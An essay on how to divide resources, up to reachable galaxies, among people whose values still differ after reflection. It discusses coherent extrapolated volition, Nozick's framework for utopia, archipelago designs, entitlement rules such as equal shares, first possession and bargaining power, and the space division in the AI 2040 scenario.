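# Dividing resources among people and groups whose values still differ after reflection

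## Why divide resources at all, and what a division must settle

A partition divides resources into shares, and the holders of each share run it by their own values under rules that bind everyone. A share might be land, computing power or a region of space. The best-known scheme of this kind in political philosophy is Robert Nozick's framework for utopia, a set of common rules under which people may form, join and leave communities. Writers on advanced AI have taken up the idea more recently because a very capable machine could carry out almost any plan for the resources people control, and somebody has to choose which one.

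Dividing resources is a way to handle disagreement that better information would not resolve. Suppose Ruth wants to use every reachable star to power as many happy lives as possible, while Daniel wants people to leave most of the stars alone because he thinks wild nature is valuable in itself. Both have learned the relevant facts, heard every argument and thought for as long as they liked. They still disagree, though neither can point to a mistake in the other's reasoning, and nobody can both use a star and leave it alone. Now suppose a trustee, government or machine is in charge of the stars and aims to serve Ruth and Daniel equally well. It could give everything to one of them, look for a single compromise plan, act only where they agree, or give each of them some of the stars.

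### Idealized values

The example depends on idealized values, meaning what a person would value after fuller information, clearer thinking and more reflection. Present wishes are a poor guide because they often rest on errors. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early paper on what a superintelligent AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred the box he asked for would not get him what he wants. Yudkowsky calls the wish behind Fred's request his volition, and calls predicting that volition under better conditions extrapolation. He proposed that the AI act on the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured in each other's company. "Coherent" limits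 the AI to wishes that many people would strongly share and few would strongly oppose.

Extrapolation can take a person's values far from where they started. Yudkowsky measures this "distance" by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and at long distance he expects them to find it incomprehensible. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique, points out that there are an astronomical number of ways to extrapolate the same minds, and the results could differ wildly.

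### How much there is to divide

In the long run, the resources to be divided are enormous. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy in space that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates its outer limit. Because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, light leaving Earth today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. These galaxies make up less than 5% of those astronomers can currently observe, and about three of them become unreachable every year.

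Shared equally among roughly eight billion people, this comes to two or three galaxies each. That figure is an uncertain upper bound. Reachable volume is proportional to the cube of travel speed, so ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much, or one galaxy for every 400 people (still more than 100 million stars per person). About 98% of all matter is either dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies, and people may never find a use for either. Ord also relies on the standard cosmological model, so the figure would need to be recalculated if the expansion does not keep accelerating.

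Abundance on this scale settles some disputes but not others. A person who wants a long, comfortable life among friends needs only a tiny part of one galaxy. Ruth's preference, however, is linear, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to her, so no number of stars would make her indifferent to getting more.

### Would people converge?

If everyone's idealized values were the same, differences in values would give no reason to divide resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that people should not count on this. Its main argument rests on the assumptions that moral facts do not exist independently of anyone's attitudes, and that the best outcome, from your standpoint, is whatever an idealized version of you would prefer. Someone who doubts objective moral truth also has little reason to believe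 that any procedure for reflection is objectively correct. So each person reflects in the way they now happen to endorse, and convergence depends on whether all these procedures lead to the same values.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think reflection would not lead everyone to the same values, because ethics has too many "free parameters", questions that consistency and factual knowledge don't settle. In the most favorable case they can find, two people both become classical utilitarians and want as much happiness as possible. The two must still agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best out of a vast range that includes many nobody has ever had. Other moral views add further questions, such as whether anything besides welfare matters, how to trade one good against another, and how quickly any returns diminish. Reflection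 also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give intuition against simplicity, and how far you are willing to let arguments move you from your starting views.

Forethought attributes people's existing agreement over health, wealth and freedom to the fact that these goods are useful for nearly any purpose, so people with quite different ultimate aims can all want them. It argues that people will want different things once technology lets them pursue those aims directly. The essay compares reflection to walking in a partly random direction. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

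The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers toward a common point, which is what is in dispute. If some moral arguments are better than others, or if having a good experience inclines people to recognize it as good, reflection might lead strangers to similar values. The essay accepts this possibility and finds convergence more likely if moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts) is true. But it adds that people might then learn the correct view and not care to act on it. Its pessimism also depends on an assumption from an earlier essay in the same series, that small differences over what is best are enough to lose most of the achievable value. The loss is small, however, for someone who would be satisfied with a modest share of resources.

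Some supporters of extrapolated volition predict the opposite, that a good extrapolation from one person's brain would give much the same answer as one from everybody's. One reason they give is that a decent person, on reflection, would want everyone else's wishes to count, and so would hand the decision to a process that includes them all. The other is that the universe is so rich that a person's selfish wants would be satisfied almost at once, leaving nearly everything for the welfare of others.

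Even if the first reason is right, it only gets people to agree on a procedure. Ruth and Daniel can both defer to a process that consults everyone, but that process must then consult Ruth and Daniel, who still disagree about the stars. The second reason depends on what people turn out to want. As Forethought notes, a person could coherently want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or want galaxies the way a collector wants coins. Billionaires today hold about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, some 6% of what that wealth would earn at a 5% real return. This is weak evidence, since few billionaires have reflected in anything like the idealized sense, but it does not suggest that generosity takes over once people have enough. Even Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page sympathetic to Yudkowsky's proposal,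 treats it as unlikely that all human beings carry the same implicit moral questions. The case for partition requires only that some people keep disagreeing about how to use large amounts of resources, which seems probable.

### The alternatives to partition

The simplest alternative to dividing resources is for one side to take everything. Its appeal depends on how much a person values each additional unit. Someone choosing between half of all resources for certain and an even chance of all or nothing will take the half if each extra unit is worth less to them than the last. If their preference is linear, like Ruth's, the two offers are worth the same to them. Most people would probably rather be sure of running their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of running ten lives. The gamble also gives everyone a reason to fight, because the prize is so large. Yudkowsky's proposal explicitly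 aims to avoid creating that motive.

Taking control can still look defensible in some cases. Arbital imagines that 90% of humanity, under any reasonable extrapolation of their wishes, would endorse a world in which they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. Should the minority who built the AI allow this out of fairness? The page suggests holding a single yes-or-no vote, based on the builders' own extrapolated wishes, on the result of extrapolating everyone's wishes. If the vote is no, the process runs again without the parts of people's reasoning that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If that fails too, the AI shuts down.

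A second alternative is to merge everyone's values into one plan and apply it everywhere. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, argues that this is probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests, and cites a long line of work on voting and preference aggregation. A compromise can also be worse than either of the positions it combines. In an example from Arbital, one scientist puts the mass of the electron at 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and another at 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴; a value halfway between the exponents would satisfy neither. But sometimes merging works better than splitting. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, a single society of blissful and wise people could give both groups nearly all they want from the same resources.

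Merged plans need a rule for what happens when talks fail, and a careless rule can be disastrous. One possible rule makes a random person dictator if negotiators cannot agree. Thomas Cederborg, whose objection the Arbital page reports and accepts, considers a population in which 1% sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and in which hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If everyone else would create heaven, the expected value of failure is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. An empty universe is worth 0, so the other 99% would do better to accept one than to let the talks fail. Dividing the resources without further rules can be just as bad. If the 1% receive a hundredth of the resources and fill it with suffering, anyone who cares about the victims faces the same total with certainty.

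The third alternative is to act only where everyone's idealized values agree. On Arbital's account, a machine that followed this rule would keep people from being destroyed and leave them to choose their own pizza toppings. In Yudkowsky's original version, a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused preference of 60%, and ruling something out takes less agreement than steering toward one particular future. He expressed doubts about these weightings in the same paper. Where people disagree, inaction still favors one side, because Daniel gets his way if nobody touches the stars, and Ruth gets hers if anyone may use a star they reach first. Some further rule has to cover what people disagree about, and partition is one candidate.

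Yudkowsky leaned some way toward division. He hoped that humanity's shared volition would fix a small set of background rules, few enough for people to learn, and would not manage the details of individual lives. But he argued against giving each person their own wish from the start. A collective process can later decide to break itself up into individual ones, while separate individuals have no way to rewrite the rules that separated them, so any mistake in those rules would last forever. He called this a one-way hatch. The reply is that a majority could use a collective start to ban things that only a minority values, and might never carry out the division.

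Another of Forethought's examples shows partition at its best. Most people turn the Milky Way into a utopia of a familiar kind, and a smaller group of utilitarians takes all the other reachable galaxies. Each side gets close to the best future it can imagine, and neither has to persuade the other. Yampolskiy goes further and proposes a simulated universe for every person, which an AI would continually adjust to that person's values. He claims that this is strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's values to go unsatisfied. That exception is too narrow, because it leaves out people like Daniel, who bears Ruth no ill will but cares about real stars. A private simulation full of untouched stars would do nothing for him while she used up the real ones. Philosophers call preferences about what other people do in their own lives or territory nosy preferences, and partition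 has trouble with all of them, including the admirable ones.

### What any partition has to decide

Yampolskiy leaves open how to allocate resources among the universes without conflict, how to stop people from sabotaging one another's universes, how to protect the physical machinery that runs them, and how to let people who share a universe "divorce". Most of these problems arise in some form wherever people divide resources by values.

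A division must first settle who holds shares. The holders might be individuals, families or whole communities, and might or might not be limited to people now alive. A commenter on the Arbital page lists several options: equal weight for each living person, for every creature whose wishes one could plausibly extrapolate, or for every human who has ever lived; weight in proportion to present influence; or a voice for future generations. The page itself favours living humans, as the easiest boundary for people to agree on, and adds that they can always choose to include others later. That would be harder after resources have been divided, because existing holders would have to give something up. A division must also settle which version of a person is in charge. Forethought suspects that many people would see their idealized self as an alien creature and would refuse its advice.

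A division must also settle the size of each share. Equal shares are an obvious starting point, but people have to agree on what should be equal. A nearby star and a distant one contain similar amounts of energy, but a person who wants to live near Earth will value the nearby one more. Much also depends on whether holders may sell their shares. If they may, Ruth can trade something near home for remote galaxies that her neighbours would never visit. But her neighbours can also trade away their whole shares in a bad year, and after enough such sales the division may look nothing like the one people agreed to.

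Communities need rules about who may join and leave, and those rules have to cover people who never chose to be there. Yudkowsky raises infants as a hard case for any scheme built on individual wishes. Parents expect a six-month-old to become an adult human, but nothing in the infant's own mind aims at that, so a machine that extrapolated only the infant's wishes might produce something very strange.

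A partition may have to forbid some acts everywhere, whatever the holder of a share thinks of them. The plainest example, from Arbital, is creating artificial people in order to hurt them, because the victims would live entirely inside the territory of an owner who sees nothing wrong with it. Each such rule protects someone but also removes some of the freedom that made the division attractive, so people with different values will disagree about how many rules to have.

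Last, someone has to enforce the division. Yampolskiy proposes a superintelligence that would act as a kind of operating system for the physical world, and he leaves its security to future work. Any enforcer must be strong enough to stop holders from seizing each other's shares, which means it could also seize every share itself.

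## Nozick's framework for utopia and the archipelago designs

The American philosopher Robert Nozick is best known for defending the minimal state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. In the first two parts of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he defends it by appeal to individual rights. In Part III, he takes up the complaint that such a state seems uninspiring. He replies that people with utopian hopes ought to want the minimal state, and tries to show this without relying on the rights he defended earlier. His argument is relevant to any division of resources because he starts with people who disagree about the best society and asks what arrangement could be best for each of them.

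### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick's argument opens with a thought experiment in which you can create a world by imagining it, and then live there. The world need not contain anyone now alive. But every rational being you put in it has the same power, so anyone who dislikes your world can imagine a better one and move there, and the inhabitants of that world can do the same. Your world continues without the people who left. Nozick calls a world an "association" if all its inhabitants are free to leave, and an "east-berlin" if some are not.

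Nozick calls a world stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would last, given that everyone there could also leave. A world in which everyone waits on you does not count as an alternative, because you would expect the others to leave. A stable world is therefore the best lasting world each inhabitant can imagine, by their own standards, which is what Nozick means by utopia.

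A world in which an absolute monarch exploits everyone else would not be stable, because the subjects could imagine the same world without the monarch and move there. More generally, a world is stable only if no group of its members could all do better by leaving to form their own. This is close to what economists call the core, the set of allocations that no group could improve on for all its members by withdrawing and dividing its own assets.

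Nozick then works out what each member would receive. Suppose a village is worth 100 units to its existing members without Mira and 130 with her, before they give her anything. They will admit her as long as she takes no more than 30. If they offer her 10, another village that would gain just as much from her can offer 11, and the bidding stops only near 30. The villages cannot collude to keep the offer low, because Mira can always imagine another village that would outbid them. So each person receives roughly their marginal contribution, the difference their presence makes to the others. Economists explain wages in a competitive market in the same way, with firms in place of villages.

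People in a world can depart from marginal contribution if they all accept another principle, such as equal shares, since anyone who rejects it will move. They can also make gifts. Marginal contribution measures what the others give up for Mira, but she may gain much more than that, because the company of talented neighbours could be worth a great deal to her without requiring them to give up anything. Nozick concludes that nobody would choose to be the only gifted person in a world of mediocre admirers, even though the admirers would give the most to have that person.

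The obvious way to cheat is to imagine people who want nothing more than to be your slaves, since they would never leave for a rival world. Nozick therefore forbids describing a world in a way that implies, by logic or by causal laws known to the person imagining it, that its inhabitants will want to live there. He admits that this restriction is a patch. Real communities are under no such restriction, and they strongly influence what their members want.

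Nozick does not prove that any stable world exists, and his definition of stability is circular, because whether one world is stable depends on whether the alternatives are. Suppose Ann lives in world A and would prefer B, Ben lives in B and would prefer A, and nobody has any other complaint. If A is stable, Ben has somewhere better to go, so B is unstable. Ann then has nowhere better to go that would last, so A is stable. But the same reasoning works starting from B, so the definition does not determine which of the two is stable. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, a detailed reconstruction of Nozick's argument, considers the circularity harmless because one can keep spelling out the condition from each world to the next, but in Ann and Ben's case that process never ends.

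### From one utopia to many

Nozick argues that the framework, in which many different communities exist side by side, is the closest real-world approximation to the model. Members can try to change their community and may refuse to admit newcomers. On this view, utopia is the set of conditions under which people can try out their ideas of a good community, and no single community has to suit everybody.

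The simplest reason for the framework is that people differ. Nozick lists about three dozen individuals, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asks the reader to describe one society that would be best for all of them, including whether it would be rural or urban, whether it would have marriage, and whether it would have private property. Even people who share the same values weigh them differently, so they will want different societies when some of one good must be given up for more of another.

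Nozick also argues that even if one kind of society is best for everyone, somebody still has to find out what it is. One method is a design device, in which people think out the ideal society and then build it. The other is a filter device, which starts with many candidates and eliminates the bad ones. A filter requires less knowledge, because people can often recognize a failure without being able to describe success. Under the framework, people do the filtering by leaving communities. Those that cannot keep their members disappear and others imitate the ones that flourish, so later founders have better examples and members have better alternatives. People can also revive an idea they once rejected, which biological evolution cannot easily do. Planners still have to think up the communities, but Nozick insists that people must then actually live in them, not just simulate them on a computer.

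This is a good argument against imposing an untested plan on everybody. But the filter selects communities that people stay in, and people can stay for bad reasons as well as good ones. A community that keeps its members ignorant of the alternatives may last longer than a better one that informs them. The filter also does nothing about a community that is pleasant for its members but harmful to outsiders, because the people it harms are not the ones deciding whether to leave.

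The framework is also supposed to appeal to people with rival visions. Someone who only wants their own kind of community to exist can fully support it, and so can a missionary, who hopes everyone will eventually be persuaded to live that way. The only people who have to oppose it are those Nozick calls imperialists, who are willing to force others into their preferred pattern, and even they will stop objecting once everyone agrees.

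Individual communities may be far less liberal than the framework. They may ban books or regulate sex, and a small communist community may require its members to share equally or leave. Nozick holds that a nation may not require this, and he gives two reasons for the difference. The first is that people in a small community have to face the nonconformist every day, while citizens of a nation need only know that nonconformists exist. The second is that a community may own its land jointly. Only the second reason could extend to a territory with millions of inhabitants, and it depends on a theory of property that Nozick develops elsewhere in the book.

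Nozick also admits to being unsure about villages with public streets. He leaves open whether a majority that may ban nudity there because it offends them may also require everyone to wear a badge certifying a donation to the needy, because they find the sight of people without one offensive.

People who have spent half their lives in a community find it hard to leave if its rules change, because they have friends and habits there. Nozick suggests that they write a clause into their original agreement entitling them to compensation for such changes, which could help pay for a move. This would protect a newcomer whom the community is eager to attract more than someone with nowhere else to apply.

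### What the real world changes

Nozick names four differences between the model and real life. In real life, we cannot create the companions we want, so the founder of a commune may find too few people willing to join. Communities affect one another, whereas in the model one world can affect another only by attracting its members. Learning about other communities and moving to them takes resources. And some communities will try to keep their members from learning about the alternatives.

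These differences undo much of what the model seemed to establish. If another village offers Mira 30 units and moving would cost her 15, her own village can pay her as little as 15 before she gains by leaving. The harder it is to leave, the more a community can take from its members, and the result about marginal contributions no longer protects them. Nozick also warns more generally that when some conditions for an ideal cannot be met, meeting all the others may be worse than giving up some of them too. He says he has made a case for the framework over arrangements further from the model, but does not claim to have proved it.

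Because communities affect one another, the framework needs a central authority. Its main job is to stop communities from invading one another or seizing people and property. It also settles disputes that the parties cannot settle peacefully and enforces each person's right to leave. Enforcing that right is complicated when, for example, a community has paid for someone's education in return for a promise to work there afterwards. Nozick does not say what such a person owes on leaving. He also does not say how to control the central authority, beyond referring readers to the existing literature on federations and the division of power.

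### Does the framework support a minimal state?

Nozick then claims that the framework is the minimal state. If so, he has a second argument for the minimal state, which readers who reject his theory of rights would still have to address. In *Stability and Utopia*, Fowler (1980) is hostile to this argument and applies to Nozick a critic's dismissal of Darwin, that the good parts of the theory are old and the new parts are bad.

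Bader is more sympathetic but also thinks the second route fails. Part of Nozick's case is that the minimal state is inspiring because it lets people pursue utopias. It may well inspire people who value choice and variety, but it is hard to see why it should inspire anyone who values neither. Many more extensive states also leave room for different kinds of communities.

A stronger argument is that any rule beyond the minimal state's functions will rule out some community that somebody might consider ideal. If nobody wants such a community, the rule has no effect, so the state doesn't need it. Bader concludes that the minimal state is the most extensive state that could allow everyone to belong to the community they think best, whatever people want.

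This limits how much the state may do but sets no minimum, so it is compatible with a state that protects only paying customers, or with no state at all. It also gives no account of property, although the central authority has to know what each community owns in order to protect it. On this definition, a society is utopian if everyone in it is content with their community, so someone could make a society utopian by killing or brainwashing the discontented. Nozick could reply by extending his ban on designing people's wants, but he would then be relying on a moral rule about how to treat people, which he wanted to avoid.

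The two routes contradict each other about contracts. Suppose someone signs a contract to stay in a community for ten years and comes to hate it after three. Nozick's theory of rights allows the community to hold them to the contract, but under the utopian argument this outcome is a failure, because they are stuck somewhere they no longer think best.

Fowler objects that some communities will see the minimal state as forcing its own ideals on them. Bader answers that the framework bans imperialist conduct but not imperialist communities, which can run their own affairs as they please. He concedes, however, that any framework imposes something on people who would have preferred a different one. He argues that utopia has to be best for everyone, so it can only include preferences that everyone could satisfy together, which he takes to be preferences about one's own community. This excludes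 all nosy preferences, both the imperialist's and Daniel's, so the framework satisfies everyone in this restricted sense partly by not counting what Daniel cares about most.

Preferences about one's own community can also conflict. Bader describes a community that cannot survive without one particular member, who would rather live elsewhere. In Nozick's model the others could imagine a replacement, but in real life either that member or everyone else must settle for second best.

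Bader uses this case to challenge a last argument for the minimal state, that it is the best practical means of getting closer to utopia. If the aim is for as many people as possible to have the community they want, then forcing the reluctant member to stay looks like the right policy, but Nozick's theory of rights forbids it. Other cases favour a state that does more than Nozick allows. People may remain in a poor community because they cannot afford to move, because they wrongly believe that a better one would collapse, or because each is waiting for the others to go first. A state might help by paying moving costs or subsidizing experiments. Whether such help would do more good than harm is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from place to place.

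So the framework permits a minimal state but gives little reason to stop there. Bader thinks Part III is best read as additional support for a conclusion that the rest of the book has to establish. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that the case for the state in Part I fails at every step, and if Warren is right, Part III cannot make up for that failure.

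### Later designs

Later writers kept the idea of many communities but disagreed about how much authority to place above them. *Patchwork* (2008), which the software developer Curtis Yarvin published under the name Mencius Moldbug, has no central authority. It divides the world into a very large number of small sovereign states, each run for profit by a joint-stock company. Residents have no vote. Their protection is that they can leave, and a company loses money when it drives them away. This may work while the company competes for residents, but a company that has begun to treat people badly has the most to gain from closing its border, and no higher authority can make it reopen the border.

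In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas gives the central authority a small role. The term "archipelago" has come to mean a society of many self-governing communities under a limited central authority that protects peace and the freedom to leave. Kukathas's communities need not share any idea of justice and are held together by mutual toleration. The basic freedom is to associate with others and to part from them. The state keeps order but does not try to make the communities internally liberal, even where they treat some of their members harshly. Kukathas's account is close to Nozick's framework, with less emphasis on utopia and more on living with people whose practices one finds repugnant.

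The blogger Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes the version with the most active central authority. He starts with a problem in the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If harm means only violence and theft, the rule doesn't cover things like tobacco advertising, which leads more people to smoke. If it includes indirect harms, everyone can use the rule against their opponents. One side wants to ban gay marriage for its supposed effects on public health, and the other wants to ban religious schools because some pupils may grow up to commit hate crimes. The argument never ends. Alexander proposes letting people who worry about an indirect harm live together under rules against it.

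He imagines a wizard who discovers an empty archipelago and offers a free ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Each colony has a charter and whatever government its founders like, from absolute monarchy to direct democracy. Above the colonies is a united government, UniGov, which uses an army they pay for to stop them from making war and from damaging one another through pollution such as carbon emissions. UniGov also prevents anyone from sending unwanted media into a colony, or importing televisions into one that wants to live without modern technology. Anyone who wants to leave a colony can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy, and UniGov destroys any colony that tries to stop them. It also runs a capital that admits everybody, and sets rules for raising children.

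UniGov can also levy taxes. Alexander worries about parents who move to a high-tax community for its schools and go home once their children have grown up. He suggests charging them extra tax after they leave, payable either to the old community or to UniGov. He also includes redistribution from richer communities to poorer ones.

Alexander says that apart from the provisions on children and taxes, this government does little except keep communities from using force against each other, but his own list of its duties also includes controlling pollution and media. Both require UniGov to decide what counts as an unwelcome effect on somebody else, which is the question the archipelago was meant to avoid. Carbon emissions are an easy case, but Daniel could also say that Ruth harms him whenever she uses a star, and UniGov would have to rule on it. Separate communities remove many quarrels about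 indirect harm, and the rest go to a central government with an army.

The main objection is about who would run the central government. *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a reply on LessWrong, raises it after arguing that nothing about real politics follows from a story that needs a magician and an empty land to get started. Alexander does not say who serves in the army or commands it, who chooses the teachers and the curriculum, or what checks there are on any of them. The communities pay taxes to a government in which they have no stated voice, and Alexander assumes that most people will be happy to pay.

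Commenters under the same post best answer the first half of this. They argue that a model can leave out most of reality and still help people think about the part it describes. On their reading, Alexander offers the archipelago as a standard for judging whether a real decision moves society towards it or away. This fits what he wrote. He says that there is no empty frontier, and that few Americans move to another state or to Canada for political reasons even though they easily could. His practical suggestions are modest. For instance, he argues that a Canadian province should not refuse to accredit a conservative Christian law school merely because outsiders dislike its rules, since students who object can study elsewhere.

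The reply leaves open the question of who controls the centre, and the commenters' own example shows why that matters. One of them suggests that the secession of California or Texas would be a step towards the archipelago. Secession would create more separate governments, but it would also end the guarantee that Americans can move freely between Texas and the other states, which a government above Texas now provides.

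## Rules for deciding who gets what share

Nozick's central authority protects whatever each community already owns, and Alexander's colonists sail to islands that nobody has claimed. Neither design explains how to divide land that several groups want and none yet holds. Dividing it requires an entitlement rule, which sets what each holder starts with. People may later trade shares for mutual benefit, but what they can get depends on what they start with.

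### Equal shares and shares by wealth

The simplest rule gives every living person the same amount, which on Ord's figures is two or three galaxies each. The usual justification is that nobody made the stars, so nobody can claim a larger share as a reward for producing them.

The main objection to equal shares is that they take no account of what people will do with them, and most people don't know how to run a galaxy. *Splitting the Sun Equally*, a fictional sketch, suggests one answer. Everyone in it owns an equal slice of sunlight, and people whose solar panels catch more than their slice must rent the extra from other owners. Owners post their prices in a database, and the state matches each panel owner with the cheapest slice available. People can therefore own equal shares without knowing how to use them, as long as they can rent out what they don't use.

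Shares could instead follow existing wealth. *If the stars were given out today* applies this rule to 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each. If the world's households own roughly $500 trillion, people would get about four million stars for every dollar they own. Someone with no wealth would get nothing, someone with $10,000 would get two-fifths of a galaxy, and someone with $1 billion would get 40,000 galaxies.

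The best argument for dividing resources according to wealth is practical, since rich people and rich countries could block a division that ignored them, and someone has to pay for the spacecraft. But people usually defend large fortunes as rewards for work or investment, and nobody's work produced the galaxies. The outcome would also depend on who happened to be rich at the time of the division. An auction is a milder version of the same rule if everyone gets an equal part of the proceeds. The wealthy would still decide what happens in most galaxies, but they would have to pay everyone else for the right to do so.

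### First possession

An old rule lets people keep what they take first. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives the classic defence. Locke argued that people own their labour, so by working on unowned land they make the land theirs. He added the condition, now called the Lockean proviso, that they leave "enough, and as good" for others.

If people come to own unclaimed resources by working on them, as Locke proposed, each person's share depends on what counts as working on something. Nozick asks whether a private astronaut who clears a plot on Mars comes to own the plot, the whole planet or the entire uninhabited universe. Locke's theory does not settle this, so people would need a convention. Someone's share could change a billionfold depending on whether the convention lets them claim any place their probe lands or only what their settlement uses.

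The proviso also causes trouble when the resource is scarce. Suppose 101 people each want one of 100 stars. Whoever takes the hundredth star leaves nothing for the last person, and so breaks the proviso. The ninety-ninth taker therefore left no star that the next person could rightfully take, and so broke it too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier taker, so the proviso, read strictly, forbids anyone to own a star.

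Nozick avoids this result with a weaker proviso, under which you may take something as long as nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed open for everyone to use. Losing the chance to claim it doesn't count as a loss, and the taker may compensate people who do lose. But if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner still may not charge whatever they like, because travellers could otherwise have drunk there for free.

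Nozick's version, however, permits almost any claim to galaxies. People without ships get nothing from an unowned galaxy, so someone who claims a million galaxies leaves them no worse off. They might have done much better if everyone had shared the galaxies, but Nozick's test doesn't include that comparison. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made the same objection to Nozick's theory of property in general.

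First possession also rewards speed. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that settlers might burn much of the energy in the stars they reach just to launch faster probes at the next ones. The future would then go disproportionately to people who care about acquiring things and little else. According to the essay, nobody knows how much energy would be wasted, since that depends on how quickly settlers could harvest a star.

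Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could use it to grab unowned resources within the solar system. One argument in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* is that a one-year lead would be decisive, but that nobody would get one because every faction with self-replicating factories would already be expanding as fast as it could. That may be true of evenly matched rivals, but their competition would do little to protect countries without the technology.

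### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

International law already restricts first possession in space. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the main spacefaring states have ratified, forbids any country to appropriate outer space or a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty does not mention private owners or specify whether someone may own material after removing it from the ground. *Star Wars*, from the left-wing think tank Common Wealth, favours a broad reading that bans both kinds of ownership, on the grounds that private property depends on a state to guarantee it, and a state that cannot hold title to the Moon cannot grant title to anyone else. The United States reads the article more narrowly. Since 2015 its law has let Americans own what they extract from asteroids, while disclaiming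 sovereignty over the asteroids. Luxembourg and several other countries have passed similar laws. These national choices matter because, as TalksOnLaw's *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials* explains, countries implement the space treaties through their own regulations.

The distinction between a place and the material in it makes sense for a company mining ice on the Moon, but not for someone who can take apart a whole asteroid, or eventually a star. The treaty also has no rule for dividing anything. Article I requires countries to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, but it doesn't set the size of anyone's share. Governments that wanted to allocate galaxies would almost certainly need a new agreement.

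### Bargaining power and merit

In negotiations over dividing resources, powerful countries would probably demand more than equal shares. Under a rule of bargaining power, each side's share depends on what it could get if the talks failed. Suppose two blocs would otherwise go to war, after which the stronger would hold 60% of the resources and the weaker 10%, with the other 30% destroyed. If both sides value resources linearly, the standard solution, developed by the mathematician John Nash, gives each side what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal saves. The stronger bloc therefore gets 75% and the weaker 25%.

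Both blocs do better than they would by fighting, so neither has a reason to break the agreement, and they don't have to agree about justice. The objection is that the rule rewards people for being dangerous. If the weaker bloc builds enough weapons to move the outcome of the war from 60–10 to 50–20, its share under the deal rises from 25% to 35%. Children, animals and people not yet born can't threaten anyone, so they get only what others choose to give them. The philosopher John Rawls denied that giving to each according to their "threat advantage" is a conception of justice.

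Shares could also go to people who have behaved well, for instance by making real sacrifices to help others. Such people might use a galaxy with others in mind, and the prospect of a reward could encourage good conduct beforehand. But somebody has to judge who deserves a share, and once the reward is announced, selfish people who want galaxies have a strong reason to do whatever the judges count as altruism.

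### The division in *AI 2040*

The most developed recent scheme combines several of these rules. It appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The division of space is covered only in an epilogue and a supplement. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team worried that discussing which kind of auction to use for galaxies would put off Washington policymakers.

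In the epilogue, claims on space are distributed broadly, and people can sell them, including in exchange for assets on Earth. Some people buy others' galaxies, so wealth from before advanced AI partly determines who controls space. The epilogue presents this as a tolerable drawback in a world where even the poorest are rich by today's standards. Claim holders must also obey a few universal rules, including bans on slavery and torture.

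The supplement on space governance considers several modifications. People might have to wait before selling, though the supplement describes even this as somewhat paternalistic. Governments might release the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. Another option is to reserve 10% for people who behaved altruistically. The supplement also warns that basing shares on bargaining power could lead people to spend the years of fastest AI progress competing for a stronger position when they should be cooperating to reduce the risks.

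The claims are tickets, and a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement puts the expected value of each person's allotment at a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. Equal chances can still produce unequal shares. If each of 20 billion galaxies went to the winner of a separate draw in which ten billion people had equal chances, people would get two galaxies on average, but about one in seven would get none.

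A lottery also scatters people's winnings. Opper's *Suppose you are in this hypothetical future situation* described a lottery for the Milky Way's stars to six AI models and asked what they would do with their tickets. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so each person could expect to win ten or more, but those stars would probably be far apart. Four of the models favoured pooling tickets with other people, partly to get neighbouring stars. A community that wanted to live together under its own rules would likewise need to trade or pool before it had a usable territory.

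The commenter who valued the tickets has a more basic worry that a broad distribution would give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Someone replies that the obvious alternative is an all-out fight over whose values prevail, and that religious toleration has worked better than most other settlements people have tried. This is a fair reply to anyone who would prefer a fight, but it doesn't address the possibility of a peaceful deal that gives fanatics a smaller share.

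### Would resale make inequality permanent?

A critic who admires most of *AI 2040* argued that free resale would create a permanent underclass. In the critic's view, extra rooms in a mansion soon add little value, but the energy in extra galaxies can extend conscious life more or less without limit. A person with one galaxy would therefore live about a thousandth as long as a person with a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in one decade. The critic also argued that if people expect their holdings to be frozen when advanced AI arrives, they will grab as much as they can beforehand and resist any safety measure that delays their gains.

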